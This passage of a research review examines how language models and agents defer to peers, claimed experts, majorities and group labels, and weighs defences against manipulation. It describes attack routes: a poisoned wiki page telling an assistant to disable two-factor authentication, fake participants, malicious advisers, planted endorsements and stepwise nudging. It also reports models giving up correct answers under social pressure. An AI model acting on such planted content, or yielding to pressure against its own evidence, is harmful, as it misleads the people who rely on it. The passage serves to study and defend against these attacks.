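The software already identifies the speaker's broad role, since OpenAI specifies that the application, not the model, sets the role of each message. Ye and colleagues found that the model gives this correct label too little weight. A digital signature would help if the software acted on it, for instance by discarding unsigned messages before the model read them. If the signature were just more text in the prompt, the model might underweight it too.

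A correct role label can also be attached to text written by a third party. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a supplier's brochure could correctly carry the user label.

Authentication would still prevent some attacks, such as an outsider posing as the finance director or as ten colleagues at once. It would do little against an attacker who controls several genuine accounts and builds a good record for one of them, because every message would come from the account shown as its sender.

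Suppose the purchasing assistant receives only messages with verified senders. A senior procurement agent prefers supplier X on general grounds, while a junior procurement agent prefers supplier Y and attaches the current price list. The assistant knows who both agents are but still has to decide whom to believe. The official hierarchy doesn't help, because it ranks agents by their authority to give instructions, not by their knowledge of suppliers.

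Quotations raise a similar problem. If supplier X's website quotes an engineer who calls its pumps the most reliable on the market, a signature can prove that the supplier published the quotation, but not that the engineer said it, knows the subject or wasn't paid.

With majorities, the missing information is whether the members reached their views independently. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers start out equally likely, and seven agents that are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all agree, their answer has odds of

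(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁷ ≈ 376 to 1

of being right, a probability of about 99.7%. If all seven simply repeat what one of them found, the probability is still 70%. The seven signatures look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the assistant would need to know what each agent had read and whether it had seen the others' answers.

Even a genuine source can contain bad content. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, which an attacker has altered. The address is right, and the user did delegate authority to the page. OpenAI expects the assistant to stop because the instructions, which include turning off two-factor authentication, are suspicious. A false but plausible supplier recommendation on the same wiki would be much harder to detect.

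An experiment could measure how much of the problem comes from unverified identity. Two agents would disagree, one with an expert title, and the prompt would state either that the company had checked the title or that nobody had. If the expert's advantage disappeared when the title was unchecked, unverified identity would be the main fault and authentication would be a good remedy. The closest existing result is discouraging, because GPT-4o-mini gave up almost as many correct answers when Gong and colleagues attributed a wrong draft to an "unverified tool" as when they attributed it to a "teammate".

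## The case for keeping models responsive to other parties

A developer who can't tell which speakers to believe could instruct the model to ignore them all. No title or endorsement could then change the purchasing assistant's choice of supplier, but the assistant would also keep recommending a supplier that went bankrupt last week, even after three other agents had reported the bankruptcy. On this view, weighing sources is part of good judgment, and a lower conformity rate is not an improvement in itself, because it may only mean that the model ignores what other agents tell it.

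### Vigilance and distrust

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people usually benefit from believing others, who are on average mistaken no more often than the listener and know things the listener doesn't. But speakers' interests differ from the listener's, and sometimes they gain more by lying than by telling the truth. Sperber and colleagues argue that people cope by monitoring what they hear with little effort, much as pedestrians in a crowd keep an eye on each other's paths. They call this vigilance, and consider it the opposite of blind trust but not of trust itself.

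Listeners can judge a claim by its source, asking whether the speaker knows the topic and means well, or by its content, comparing it with what they already believe. A language model that reads "Assistant 2: The answer is B" can do little to judge the source, since it has no history with Assistant 2, but it can still compare B with what it knows. A sensible model would therefore hold firm on questions it knows well and give way on the others, and a single conformity rate can't distinguish that model from a stubborn one.

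### Testing models with right peers as well as wrong ones

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo measured both directions in 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects), GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). They tested 19 versions of the prompt and collected more than a million graded answers.

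Each model first answered every question alone, which sorted the questions into two pools. The ones it got right formed its "resist pool", where the peers, described as other AI assistants, later gave a wrong answer. The ones it got wrong formed its "adopt pool", where the peers gave the correct answer. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps in the first pool, as in the quizzes run by Song and colleagues. Receptivity is its counterpart for the second pool:

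receptivity = (wrong answers replaced by the peers' right one) ÷ (questions in the adopt pool)

In the resist pool, models also conform more as pressure increases. The table gives the share of right answers that models replaced with the peers' wrong one.

| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
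| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who just stated the answer, on every dataset and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat asserted confidence as grounds for suspicion and a stated reason as evidence. The claim about reasons is weaker, because the "reason" was an empty remark that the answer fits the standard interpretation, and it raised conformity in only 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and 12 on GPQA.

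Some of the overturned answers were probably lucky guesses. To reduce their share, the researchers looked only at answers that a model had already kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

The models conformed more where they knew less. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between average accuracy and conformity was −0.92. Datasets show the same pattern, with resistance falling from 74.9% on MMLU to 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, while receptivity rises from 59.6% to 70.0% and 94.3%. Someone who can't recall a date has good reason to accept the one that four colleagues agree on, so much of the 71.0% conformity on SimpleQA looks like reasonable behaviour by a model that was given false information.

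The experiment never shows the answer without a speaker, so we can't tell from it whether the peers or the repeated text influenced the models. That matters less here, because a model that ignores asserted answers avoids the wrong ones but also misses the right ones, whatever made them persuasive.

### What firmness costs

Hussain and Nielbo then tested six ways to reduce conformity, each with peers who were wrong and with peers who were right. Devil's Advocate and Question Distillation come from Zhu and colleagues. Empowered Persona and Reflection come from Weng and colleagues, and the other two are new. The table shows the change on MMLU in percentage points.

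| Method | What it changes in the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | Tells the model to ignore how the others framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | Tells the model it is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Tells the model to switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
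| Reflection | Tells the model to reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first | Asks for step-by-step work before the answer | +2.6 | +2.2 |

All but the last demand an immediate answer. If each of those five methods is a point on a plot of resistance against receptivity, and the unmodified prompt is a sixth, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes downwards. R², the share of the variation in resistance that the line accounts for, is 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA. Six points are few, but the slope is also negative within 22 of the 23 models taken separately on MMLU, and within all 23 on the other two datasets. Fitted to the MMLU averages, the line is roughly

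resistance = 104 − 0.48 × receptivity

with both in percent. Each point of resistance therefore costs about two points of receptivity.

Reflection is a good example because it has the largest effect. Suppose a model sees wrong answers from its peers on 100 MMLU questions it gets right alone, and right answers from its peers on 100 it gets wrong alone. Under the ordinary prompt, it ends with about 75 right answers in the first group and 60 in the second. With Reflection, it ends with about 83 and 44. It keeps about 8 more right answers but makes about 15 fewer corrections, so its total falls from about 135 to 127.

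Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how often the peers are right. If *d* is the share of disagreements in which the peers are right and the model is wrong, and the model is right in the rest, Reflection raises accuracy only when

7.9 × (1 − d) > 15.3 × d

which means that *d* must be below about 34%. With peers about as good as the model itself, *d* would be near 50%, and Reflection would do more harm than good.

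Hussain and Nielbo attribute the line to the fact that a wrong group and a right group look the same in the prompt. An instruction can therefore make the model favor its own answer, but can't help it recognize when it should. They wrote Anchored Reconsideration to escape this limit, but its results fell on the same line as the others. The test was harsh, though, because the model was instructed to look for a specific reason to switch but could reply with only a single letter, which left no room to write the reason down.

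#### Readiness to give way and the ability to discriminate

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two things that a conformity rate mixes together. They studied pressure from users, which makes their subject sycophancy, but the method also works for peers. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty. Let H be the share of cases in which a model gives way when the other party is right, and F the share in which it gives way when the other party is wrong. Then

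d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0, whether it always yields or never does. A higher d′ means that it yields more selectively.

If every lost right answer counts as giving way, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.91 for the ordinary prompt on Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU averages. For the five quick methods, d′ ranges from 0.80 (Reflection) to 0.94 (Question Distillation). These methods made models firmer but not noticeably more selective.

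Basta and colleagues found much the same with a prompt of their own, which told the model to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived re-examination. Without the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave way to users who claimed authority in 97% of cases where the user was wrong and 99% where the user was right. With the prompt, those figures fell to 11% and 38%. A test of resistance alone would count this as a large improvement, even though the model now rejected most valid corrections. The prompt also made OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna give way less often in both cases, and d′ did not improve.

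Scores varied far more between models than between prompts. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Mistral models stayed below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. Better discrimination is evidently possible, though adding a sentence to the prompt rarely produces it.

### When a model can check the answer itself

Reasoning before answering was the only method that raised both measures. The gains across all of MMLU were too small to distinguish from chance, so Hussain and Nielbo split the subjects into two groups. One group has 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, where a model can usually work out the answer from the question. The other has 37 subjects, such as history and law, which mostly require recall.

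| | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answers that can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, answers that need recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

In the first row, d′ rises from about 0.87 to 1.37, probably because working through a problem produces evidence that doesn't come from the peers. Many GPQA questions can be worked through, unlike those in SimpleQA, but these models averaged only 36.9% on GPQA when answering alone, so their reasoning was often wrong and gave them no reliable way to judge the group.

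The researchers chose the split after seeing the pattern, which is normally a reason for suspicion. They gave their written criterion to a rater who knew nothing about the study, and the rater agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects. The size of the gain in receptivity is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

The 9.6 points may also overstate how much peers influence the model. The adopt pool contains questions that a model got wrong when it had to answer at once. Given room to reason, it would presumably have solved some of them without any peers, and each of those would count as receptivity. None of the 19 conditions has the model reason alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of listening to peers from the effect of reasoning. The result is welcome for a developer either way.

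### Do peers correct errors as often as they cause them?

Losing receptivity matters because peers can also correct a model's errors. When Qu and colleagues tested four small models, unanimous right peers corrected 51.5% of the models' errors, compared with 32.7% for a split group, a gain of 19 points. Unanimous wrong peers had a larger effect, making the models lose 47 points more of their right answers than a split group did. The researchers conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

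The comparison is less even than it looks because the split group favored the right answer, which had three votes, while no wrong answer had more than one. The split group was therefore already pushing a model that started out wrong toward the right answer before the unanimous group appeared. The questions also differ, as Qu and colleagues point out, because those a model gets wrong tend to be harder.

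In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, by contrast, the larger models followed a unanimous group more often when it was right, on all three datasets. They corrected 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3% of their errors when the group was right, and abandoned 22.8%, 54.8% and 71.0% of their right answers when it was wrong. Model size may partly explain the difference from Qu and colleagues' results. The prompt may too, because Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation, and a model might be less likely to change an answer it can see. Results also varied among Qu and colleagues' four models. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time, right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B accepted only 5.0% of corrections.

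Song and colleagues also report that peers do more harm than good, and they give a formula for the net effect on accuracy:

change = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those lost)

Whether a model gains or loses accuracy by listening to its peers depends heavily on how often the peers are right. In the quizzes, each simulated peer chose at random between agreeing with the model and giving one of two kinds of different answer. Only one of these three choices was correct, whatever the model had first answered, so the peers were right about a third of the time. A model that is right more often than that on its own can expect to lose accuracy by listening to them. The finding is a fair warning about unreliable peers, but it doesn't show that models are worse at accepting corrections than at resisting errors.

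In Qu and colleagues' experiment, asking the model for more thought made it less responsive to correct peers as well as wrong ones. When a step was added in which the model reconsidered its answer after hearing the peers, losses to a unanimous wrong group fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but corrections from a unanimous right group also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Mostly the model had gone back to its first answer. Step-by-step reasoning lowered losses further, to 36.5%, and corrections to 32.5%. In that condition the model reasoned both before and after it saw the peers' answers, and its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer tended to keep it.

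#### Training for both directions

Training may avoid the trade-off more easily than prompting. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to later in the debate. Then they trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples that called for resisting persuasion and for accepting it.

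On a test with the same balance, average accuracy across three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9%. Training only on resistance made Llama-3.1-70B the hardest to misinform, but it also made the model resist good arguments. With balanced training, the model adopted misinformation 22.7% of the time, down from 60.8%, and stopped abandoning right answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained models mainly compared how plausible the two answers were, which is close to what Sperber and colleagues mean by checking content.

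The models are from 2024. The same procedure produced the training and test dialogues, and nobody in the test dialogues was trying to find arguments that would defeat the trained model.

### The security reply

Someone defending a system against attack can accept all this and still object to judging responsiveness by its average benefit. Honest peers are right or wrong more or less by accident, but an attacker speaks up only when the answer they are pushing is false and the model's mistake is worth something to them. The average benefit of listening to honest peers therefore puts no limit on the harm an attacker can do.

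In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) measured how much advice helps or harms a model's performance. They had six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, carry out 24 small tasks, which involved finding a safe download among infected websites, picking the best offer among scams, and choosing which code change to merge. Another model, which knew the best choice, sent advice. Helpful advice raised the success rate by 19.9 points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. The adviser wrote whole arguments, so these results measure persuasion in general, not the effect of social cues.

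Listening to advisers would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about a third of them were malicious (19.9 ÷ 60.5 is 33%), but this assumes that every task matters equally, and some matter much more than others. An assistant might save a little money on each of a hundred routine orders by listening to other agents, while an attacker could stay quiet, or even be helpful, until a large contract comes up.

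Reflection is no longer a bad trade-off when the peers come from an attacker, because those peers are always wrong and only the 7.9 points of added resistance count. That resistance doesn't make the model much safer, however. The model would still lose about 17% of its right answers, down from 25%, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will get through.

Stronger defences can remove nearly all the benefit of advice. Robinson and colleagues built one that asks the model to choose without seeing the advice and, separately, to rate the advised action from −1 to 1. It then follows the advice only if its trust in the adviser exceeds the model's usual success rate. This recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advisers but removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from helpful ones, so advice of either kind made little difference.

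The settings explain why. If trust starts at 0.5, then after one piece of advice rated *v* (above zero) it becomes

trust = 0.5 + 0.25 × v²

A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone needs trust above 0.7 to follow advice, which requires *v* to be above 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice was 0.54, so in a task with a single decision, the defence would reject most good advice along with the bad. The ratings were still informative, since malicious advice averaged −0.47, and a rule that gave them more weight might keep more of the benefit.

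#### Ignoring the label but not the message

The stronger part of the security reply is that a system can ignore a social cue and still consider what the speaker says. Prompts like Reflection affect whether a model favors its own answer or its peers' answer, while a speaker's title mostly affects which peer it favors. If the title is unrelated to who is right, removing it should not make the model less accurate.

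Qu and colleagues' results fit this. When they gave one of the six peers in the split group a title such as "team leader", the models lost more right answers (20.6% instead of 15.6%) and corrected fewer errors (30.4% instead of 32.7%). Deleting the title would therefore improve both resistance and receptivity. Adding more titled peers made models more likely to move to those peers' answer, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong, so titles were about equally persuasive either way. Of the four prompts that clearly raised resistance on MMLU, Question Distillation, which told models to disregard framing, also had the best trade-off between resistance and receptivity.

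Hiding a cue from the model works only if the cue carries no information. A record of accurate answers is evidence of reliability, and a model that never sees it has to treat reliable and unreliable agents alike. Qu and colleagues suggest basing any extra weight on measured reliability instead of an agent's title. Among the cues in the earlier experiments, shirt colours and group names are easy to give up, but expertise is harder because real experts do know more.

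Without labels, a model must also rely more on judging content, which it may do badly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models could recognise fabricated statistics in isolation but accepted the same statistics when combining several sources. Some models noted the fabrication in their reasoning and still endorsed the source.

For some actions, a developer can set a rule so that the model doesn't have to judge whom to believe. Basta and colleagues also ran their models as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned at least 96% of its right answers under every kind of user pressure, never changed an address without that confirmation in 960 conversations. It also carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. The much smaller Ministral 3B broke the rule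 in 36% of the unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority. A rule like this suits actions that depend on a condition software can check. Choosing between two suppliers doesn't, so the assistant still has to listen to other parties and judge what they say.

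## Whether the effects hold in frontier models and when models reason

Most of the experiments described so far used small or older models and had them answer with a single letter. Companies now deploy far more capable models, many of which can reason at length before replying. If social cues don't work on these models when they reason, the cues are mainly a risk for cheap or outdated systems.

### Six frontier models and a missing word

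*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on current models. For this paper, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran a version of Asch's experiment in October 2026 on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The models chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence, whereas Asch's participants compared lines. In one of the ten sentences, a student called Anna can't shake a feeling of ____ when she sees the trigonometry problems on her exam.

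Each model first filled each gap 100 times in its own words. The researchers recorded the words it wrote at least 5 times and had another model supply words it had never written, at three distances in meaning from the word it wrote most often. The model then chose another 100 times among four options: the two words being compared and two fillers. The researchers then repeated this step with 1, 2, 5 or 10 "participants" listed in the prompt, who all gave whichever of the two words the model had picked less often. The table compares the model's most frequent word with each kind of alternative. The shift is the rise in the alternative's share of the model's choices.

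| Word the participants gave | Average shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant rise at some group size |
|---|---|---|
| Another word the model often writes itself | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| A near synonym it never wrote | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| A word with partly the same meaning | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| A word with a different meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

GPT-6 Sol, for example, never chose "anxiety" over "dread" for Anna's sentence when it answered alone. After five participants said "anxiety", it chose "anxiety" 96 times out of 100. It never chose "excitement", even after ten participants said it.

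Most of the effect appeared with five participants. Between five and ten, the average shift changed by less than 3 points, and in GPT-6 Sol it usually fell (to 68 out of 100 for "anxiety"). With ten participants, the shift towards another favoured word was 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 but 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. On one question, one model moved the other way, choosing "deserted" over "empty" 43% of the time alone but only 2% after ten participants had recommended "deserted".

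So a few fake participants could help an attacker a lot when two answers are about equally good, but not when the false answer is plainly wrong. Writing "anxiety" instead of "dread" isn't a mistake, though, so there is little reason for a model to resist. Choosing between two suppliers of similar merit is comparable, except that someone profits from the choice. The zero in the last row offers limited reassurance, because "excitement" makes no sense in Anna's sentence, while an attacker's false claim would normally be plausible.

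Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model away from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, with a few agents backing each one. Their data support only the early steps. Ten participants produced a shift of 43 points when the choice was between a near synonym and a word with partly the same meaning. But the average shift stayed below 1 point when the choice was between the partly similar word and one with a different meaning, so the series would stop before it reached a plainly wrong answer. Each trial was also a new conversation, so no model had already conceded an earlier step.

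The experiment shows that frontier models still conform, but not that a social cue can change whom they defer to, mainly because the participants are anonymous and unanimous. They have numbers but no titles, groups or track records, and no rival participants back the other word. The experiment also lacks a no-source condition, so a bare line reading "anxiety" might have had the same effect.

### Labels on commercial models from early 2026

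The claimed identity of a source affected the answers of commercial models that were current in spring 2026. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The models had to reply with only a letter and no reasoning. One sentence in the prompt said that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The source varied, but the wrong option for each question stayed the same. The table shows how often models switched to that option on questions they had answered correctly without the sentence.

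| Source of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| A student, who "guessed" | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Most people who saw the question | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 17.0% |
| A source that is correct 20% of the time | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| A source that is correct 90% of the time | 20.3% | 9.6% |

Replacing "another AI assistant" with "a subject expert" raised the rate at which the model followed the source by about 36 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 followed an AI assistant, a student and a usually wrong source at about the same rate, so it may move to the named option about 7% of the time regardless of who names it. Only the expert clearly raised the rate above that level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an unnamed "subject expert" more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, which is hard to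 justify unless experts are almost never wrong.

Both models got fewer than half of these hard questions right without help, so they must have guessed many of the right answers they later gave up. Switching rates also differed by language. Averaged over the four kinds of people and assistants in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 3.8% of English cases but in 20% to 24% of cases in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Even if the expert caused every English switch, the model would have switched in only about 15% of the English cases with the expert. The English questions came from a different and easier set, so the gap may reflect difficulty more than language.

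*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that claiming expertise hardly helped a user persuade them. This was a test of sycophancy, since the source was the user. The user asked a question, then pushed a wrong answer or a personal opinion for three more turns. With reasoning off, the models ended up endorsing that answer or opinion in 15.0% of conversations when the user just repeated it, 15.9% when the user also claimed twenty years of study, and 17.4% when the user said that everyone else agreed. Differences that small could be due to chance.

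*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports a similar pattern. In its tests, a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed models 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think.

Both results are consistent with Ravikiran and Vohra's, because a credential can add little to a plain assertion even when swapping one label for another has a large effect, as with Hu and Qu's unattributed lines.

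### What reasoning does to group labels

Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiments on group labels, but had the 12 models explain their reasoning before giving a letter instead of replying with just the letter. Conformity to seven unlabelled participants who were all wrong fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the influence of the labels shrank even more.

| Groups | Gap when answering at once | Rates when reasoning first (own group, other group) | Gap when reasoning first |
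|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 12.2 points | 8.0%, 4.8% | 3.2 points |
| Own model family and GPT | 9.5 points | 8.1%, 4.7% | 3.4 points |
| AI and human | 5.6 points | 8.1%, 7.4% | 0.7 points |

Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes most of the effect of group identity, leaving only a small effect for the colours. That may be slightly too strong for the model families, where the gap is as large as it is for the colours. They compared each group with the unlabelled majority rather than with the other group, and two modest differences in opposite directions can each fall short of significance but together make a real gap between the groups. Still, a 3-point gap is much less useful to an attacker than a 12-point gap.

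Reasoning also reduces the effect in the colour swap, the comparison that came closest to measuring redirection. With reasoning, conformity is 8.6% when six Blue participants are wrong and one Green participant is right, and 3.4% when the colours are swapped. The difference between the two is about 5 points, down from about 20 without reasoning.

Only one effect of identity appeared in all three groupings. When the wrong majority belonged to the other group, a correct ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to an average of 3.9%, compared with 6.7% for the unlabelled majority. This helped the model because the ally was right. An attacker would try the reverse, with a lone member of the model's own group who is wrong and a majority of outsiders who are right, but nobody tested that.

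Size and reasoning also seem to reinforce each other. Among the four models with at least 27 billion parameters, reasoning lowered conformity to the unlabelled majority from 7.1% to 2.6%. The rate would probably be even lower on questions that a frontier model can answer reliably.

Soffer and colleagues tested the strongest cue in their study, the safety credential, only when models answered immediately, without reasoning. A model that reasons might dismiss a colour as irrelevant but still treat the label "safety-audited agent" as a good reason to defer. They point out that developers often limit or skip reasoning to save money, which would bring back the original effects.

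### When reasoning makes models more compliant

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, found the opposite. They asked nine models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, questions with two options. A note before each question said that leading experts, or a large majority, backed one option. Half the notes favoured the right answer and half the wrong one.

Asking the models to reason made them more likely to follow both misleading notes and corrections. On moral questions, they abandoned 37.1% of their right answers after a misleading note when they answered immediately and 50.7% when they reasoned. Reasoning also raised the share of corrections they accepted from 36.8% to 51.0%. On factual questions, it raised the share of right answers they abandoned from 31.8% to 47.4%.

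The prompt limited the reasoning to one or two sentences, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, because GPT-4o deferred even more when it could reason at length. On moral questions where experts backed the wrong option, Kim and Flanigan found that it gave up 10% of its right answers with no reasoning, 32% with brief reasoning and 56% with no limit.

The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement with Soffer and colleagues either. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and both included Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The disagreement must come from the questions, the cues or the way the researchers counted.

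The type of question probably matters most. Soffer and colleagues used mostly logic puzzles and science questions, which a model can often work out. Kim and Flanigan drew their factual questions from common misconceptions, the humanities and the social sciences, where a model has to recall the answer. This fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that reasoning avoids the trade-off between resistance and receptivity only on subjects where models can work out the answer.

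On the moral questions, the models agreed with the dataset's labels 50.3% of the time before any note appeared, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, it can't tell "right" notes from "wrong" ones and will follow both equally often. Kim and Flanigan call this direction-blind compliance and treat it as a distinct failure, but it may only show that the models' moral judgments differ from the dataset's labels.

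The cues also differ. Participants who each give only a letter offer the model nothing to reason about, but a note saying that award-winning experts consider option A the only correct answer can serve as a premise. Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 cases in which a model reasoned and then gave in. On moral questions, the model included the note in its argument in 82% of cases. On factual questions, it reasoned to the right conclusion in 35% of cases but then gave the wrong option. In one example, the model explained that turning up the volume changes a sound wave's amplitude and not its frequency, rejected option B for that reason, and then answered B.

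Measured compliance also depends on how answers are counted. With only two options, a model that abandons the right answer for any reason must choose the one the note favoured, so ordinary instability looks like compliance. Soffer and colleagues mostly used questions with more options and counted only switches to the majority's answer. But the peers in their main test were always wrong, so the fall in conformity can't show whether reasoning made the models better at telling when peers were right or just less likely to change their answers.

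#### Longer reasoning in newer models

Prompting an older model to explain itself is a weak substitute for the long reasoning that developers now train into their models. Yang and colleagues tested this trained reasoning by running Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna once with reasoning off and once with it at maximum. The table shows how often each model ended up endorsing the position the user pushed.

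| | Claude Sonnet 5, off | Claude Sonnet 5, maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna, off | GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard logic puzzles | 19.2% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Personal choices | 44.2% | 25.2% | 91.0% | 89.6% |

The puzzles describe a row of houses and ask, for example, who owns which pet. The hard versions required the model to combine between 4 and 16 clues to rule out the user's answer. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24.4% of them before the user pushed back, and at maximum it solved 98.1%. It stopped giving in because it now knew the answer. (For Claude Sonnet 5, the fall is partly due to missing data, since its reasoning on some of the largest puzzles ran past the length limit. On conversations that finished under both settings, it fell by 7.8 points.)

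Results from the other models support this explanation. With reasoning off, all eight models combined gave in on 3.5% of the hard puzzles they could usually solve and 35.5% of those they usually couldn't. Getting the first answer right by luck made little difference. On puzzles they usually failed, models abandoned 38.6% of their correct answers, about the same as the rate at which they gave in when their first answer was wrong. This is another reason to be careful with the results of Ravikiran and Vohra, who counted any correct first answer, including lucky guesses.

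Maximum reasoning made no real difference to GPT-5.6 Luna on personal choices, such as whether to relax with a warm bath or a slow walk, which have no answer to work out. A choice between suppliers can be worked out only in part. An assistant can check prices and delivery dates, but it may have to take someone's word for how reliable a supplier is, so a social cue could still sway the decision.

The frontier experiment with missing words weakly suggests that models can still be swayed on close calls when they reason. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used each model's default settings, and *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5. That model had the smallest shift towards another favoured word, but the shift was still considerable, at 33 points. The evidence is weak because Claude Opus 5.5 adjusts how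 much it reasons and may have reasoned very little for a one-word answer.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that better reasoning strengthens conformity. After a round of debate, five copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode agreed with one another more closely than five copies of Qwen2.5-7B did. But these are different models, and Qwen3-8B got 87.2% of the questions right alone, compared with 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Agents that converge on the right answer will also agree closely, so the comparison is weak evidence about deference.

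### What the newest evaluations leave untested

As of early December 2026, no published test of GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemini 4 or any later model appears to have changed a third party's identity while keeping that party's answer fixed. Basta and colleagues came closest, with two GPT-6 models, but in their work the person claiming authority was the user, and a model has more reason to defer to its user than to a stranger on a web page.

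*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) includes a test in which a false claim about a patient's records comes from a clinical authority named in those records. It reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally gave in to pressure. But the prompt that uses the authority is the last of five increasingly forceful prompts, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the added force.

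Developers publish their own test results in the system cards that accompany new models. These cover two related problems, one of which is sycophancy. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had readily followed the imaginary expert. The improvement may extend to experts the user mentions, but sycophancy tests mostly concern the user's own views.

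The other problem is prompt injection. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Commands hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

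Low success rates like these don't carry over to endorsements, which contain no command, and could even make endorsements more attractive to attackers. When planted commands worked most of the time, attackers didn't need anything subtler. If those commands now fail in more than 96% of attempts, a line of praise that changes one close decision in ten would be useful to an attacker, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and task.

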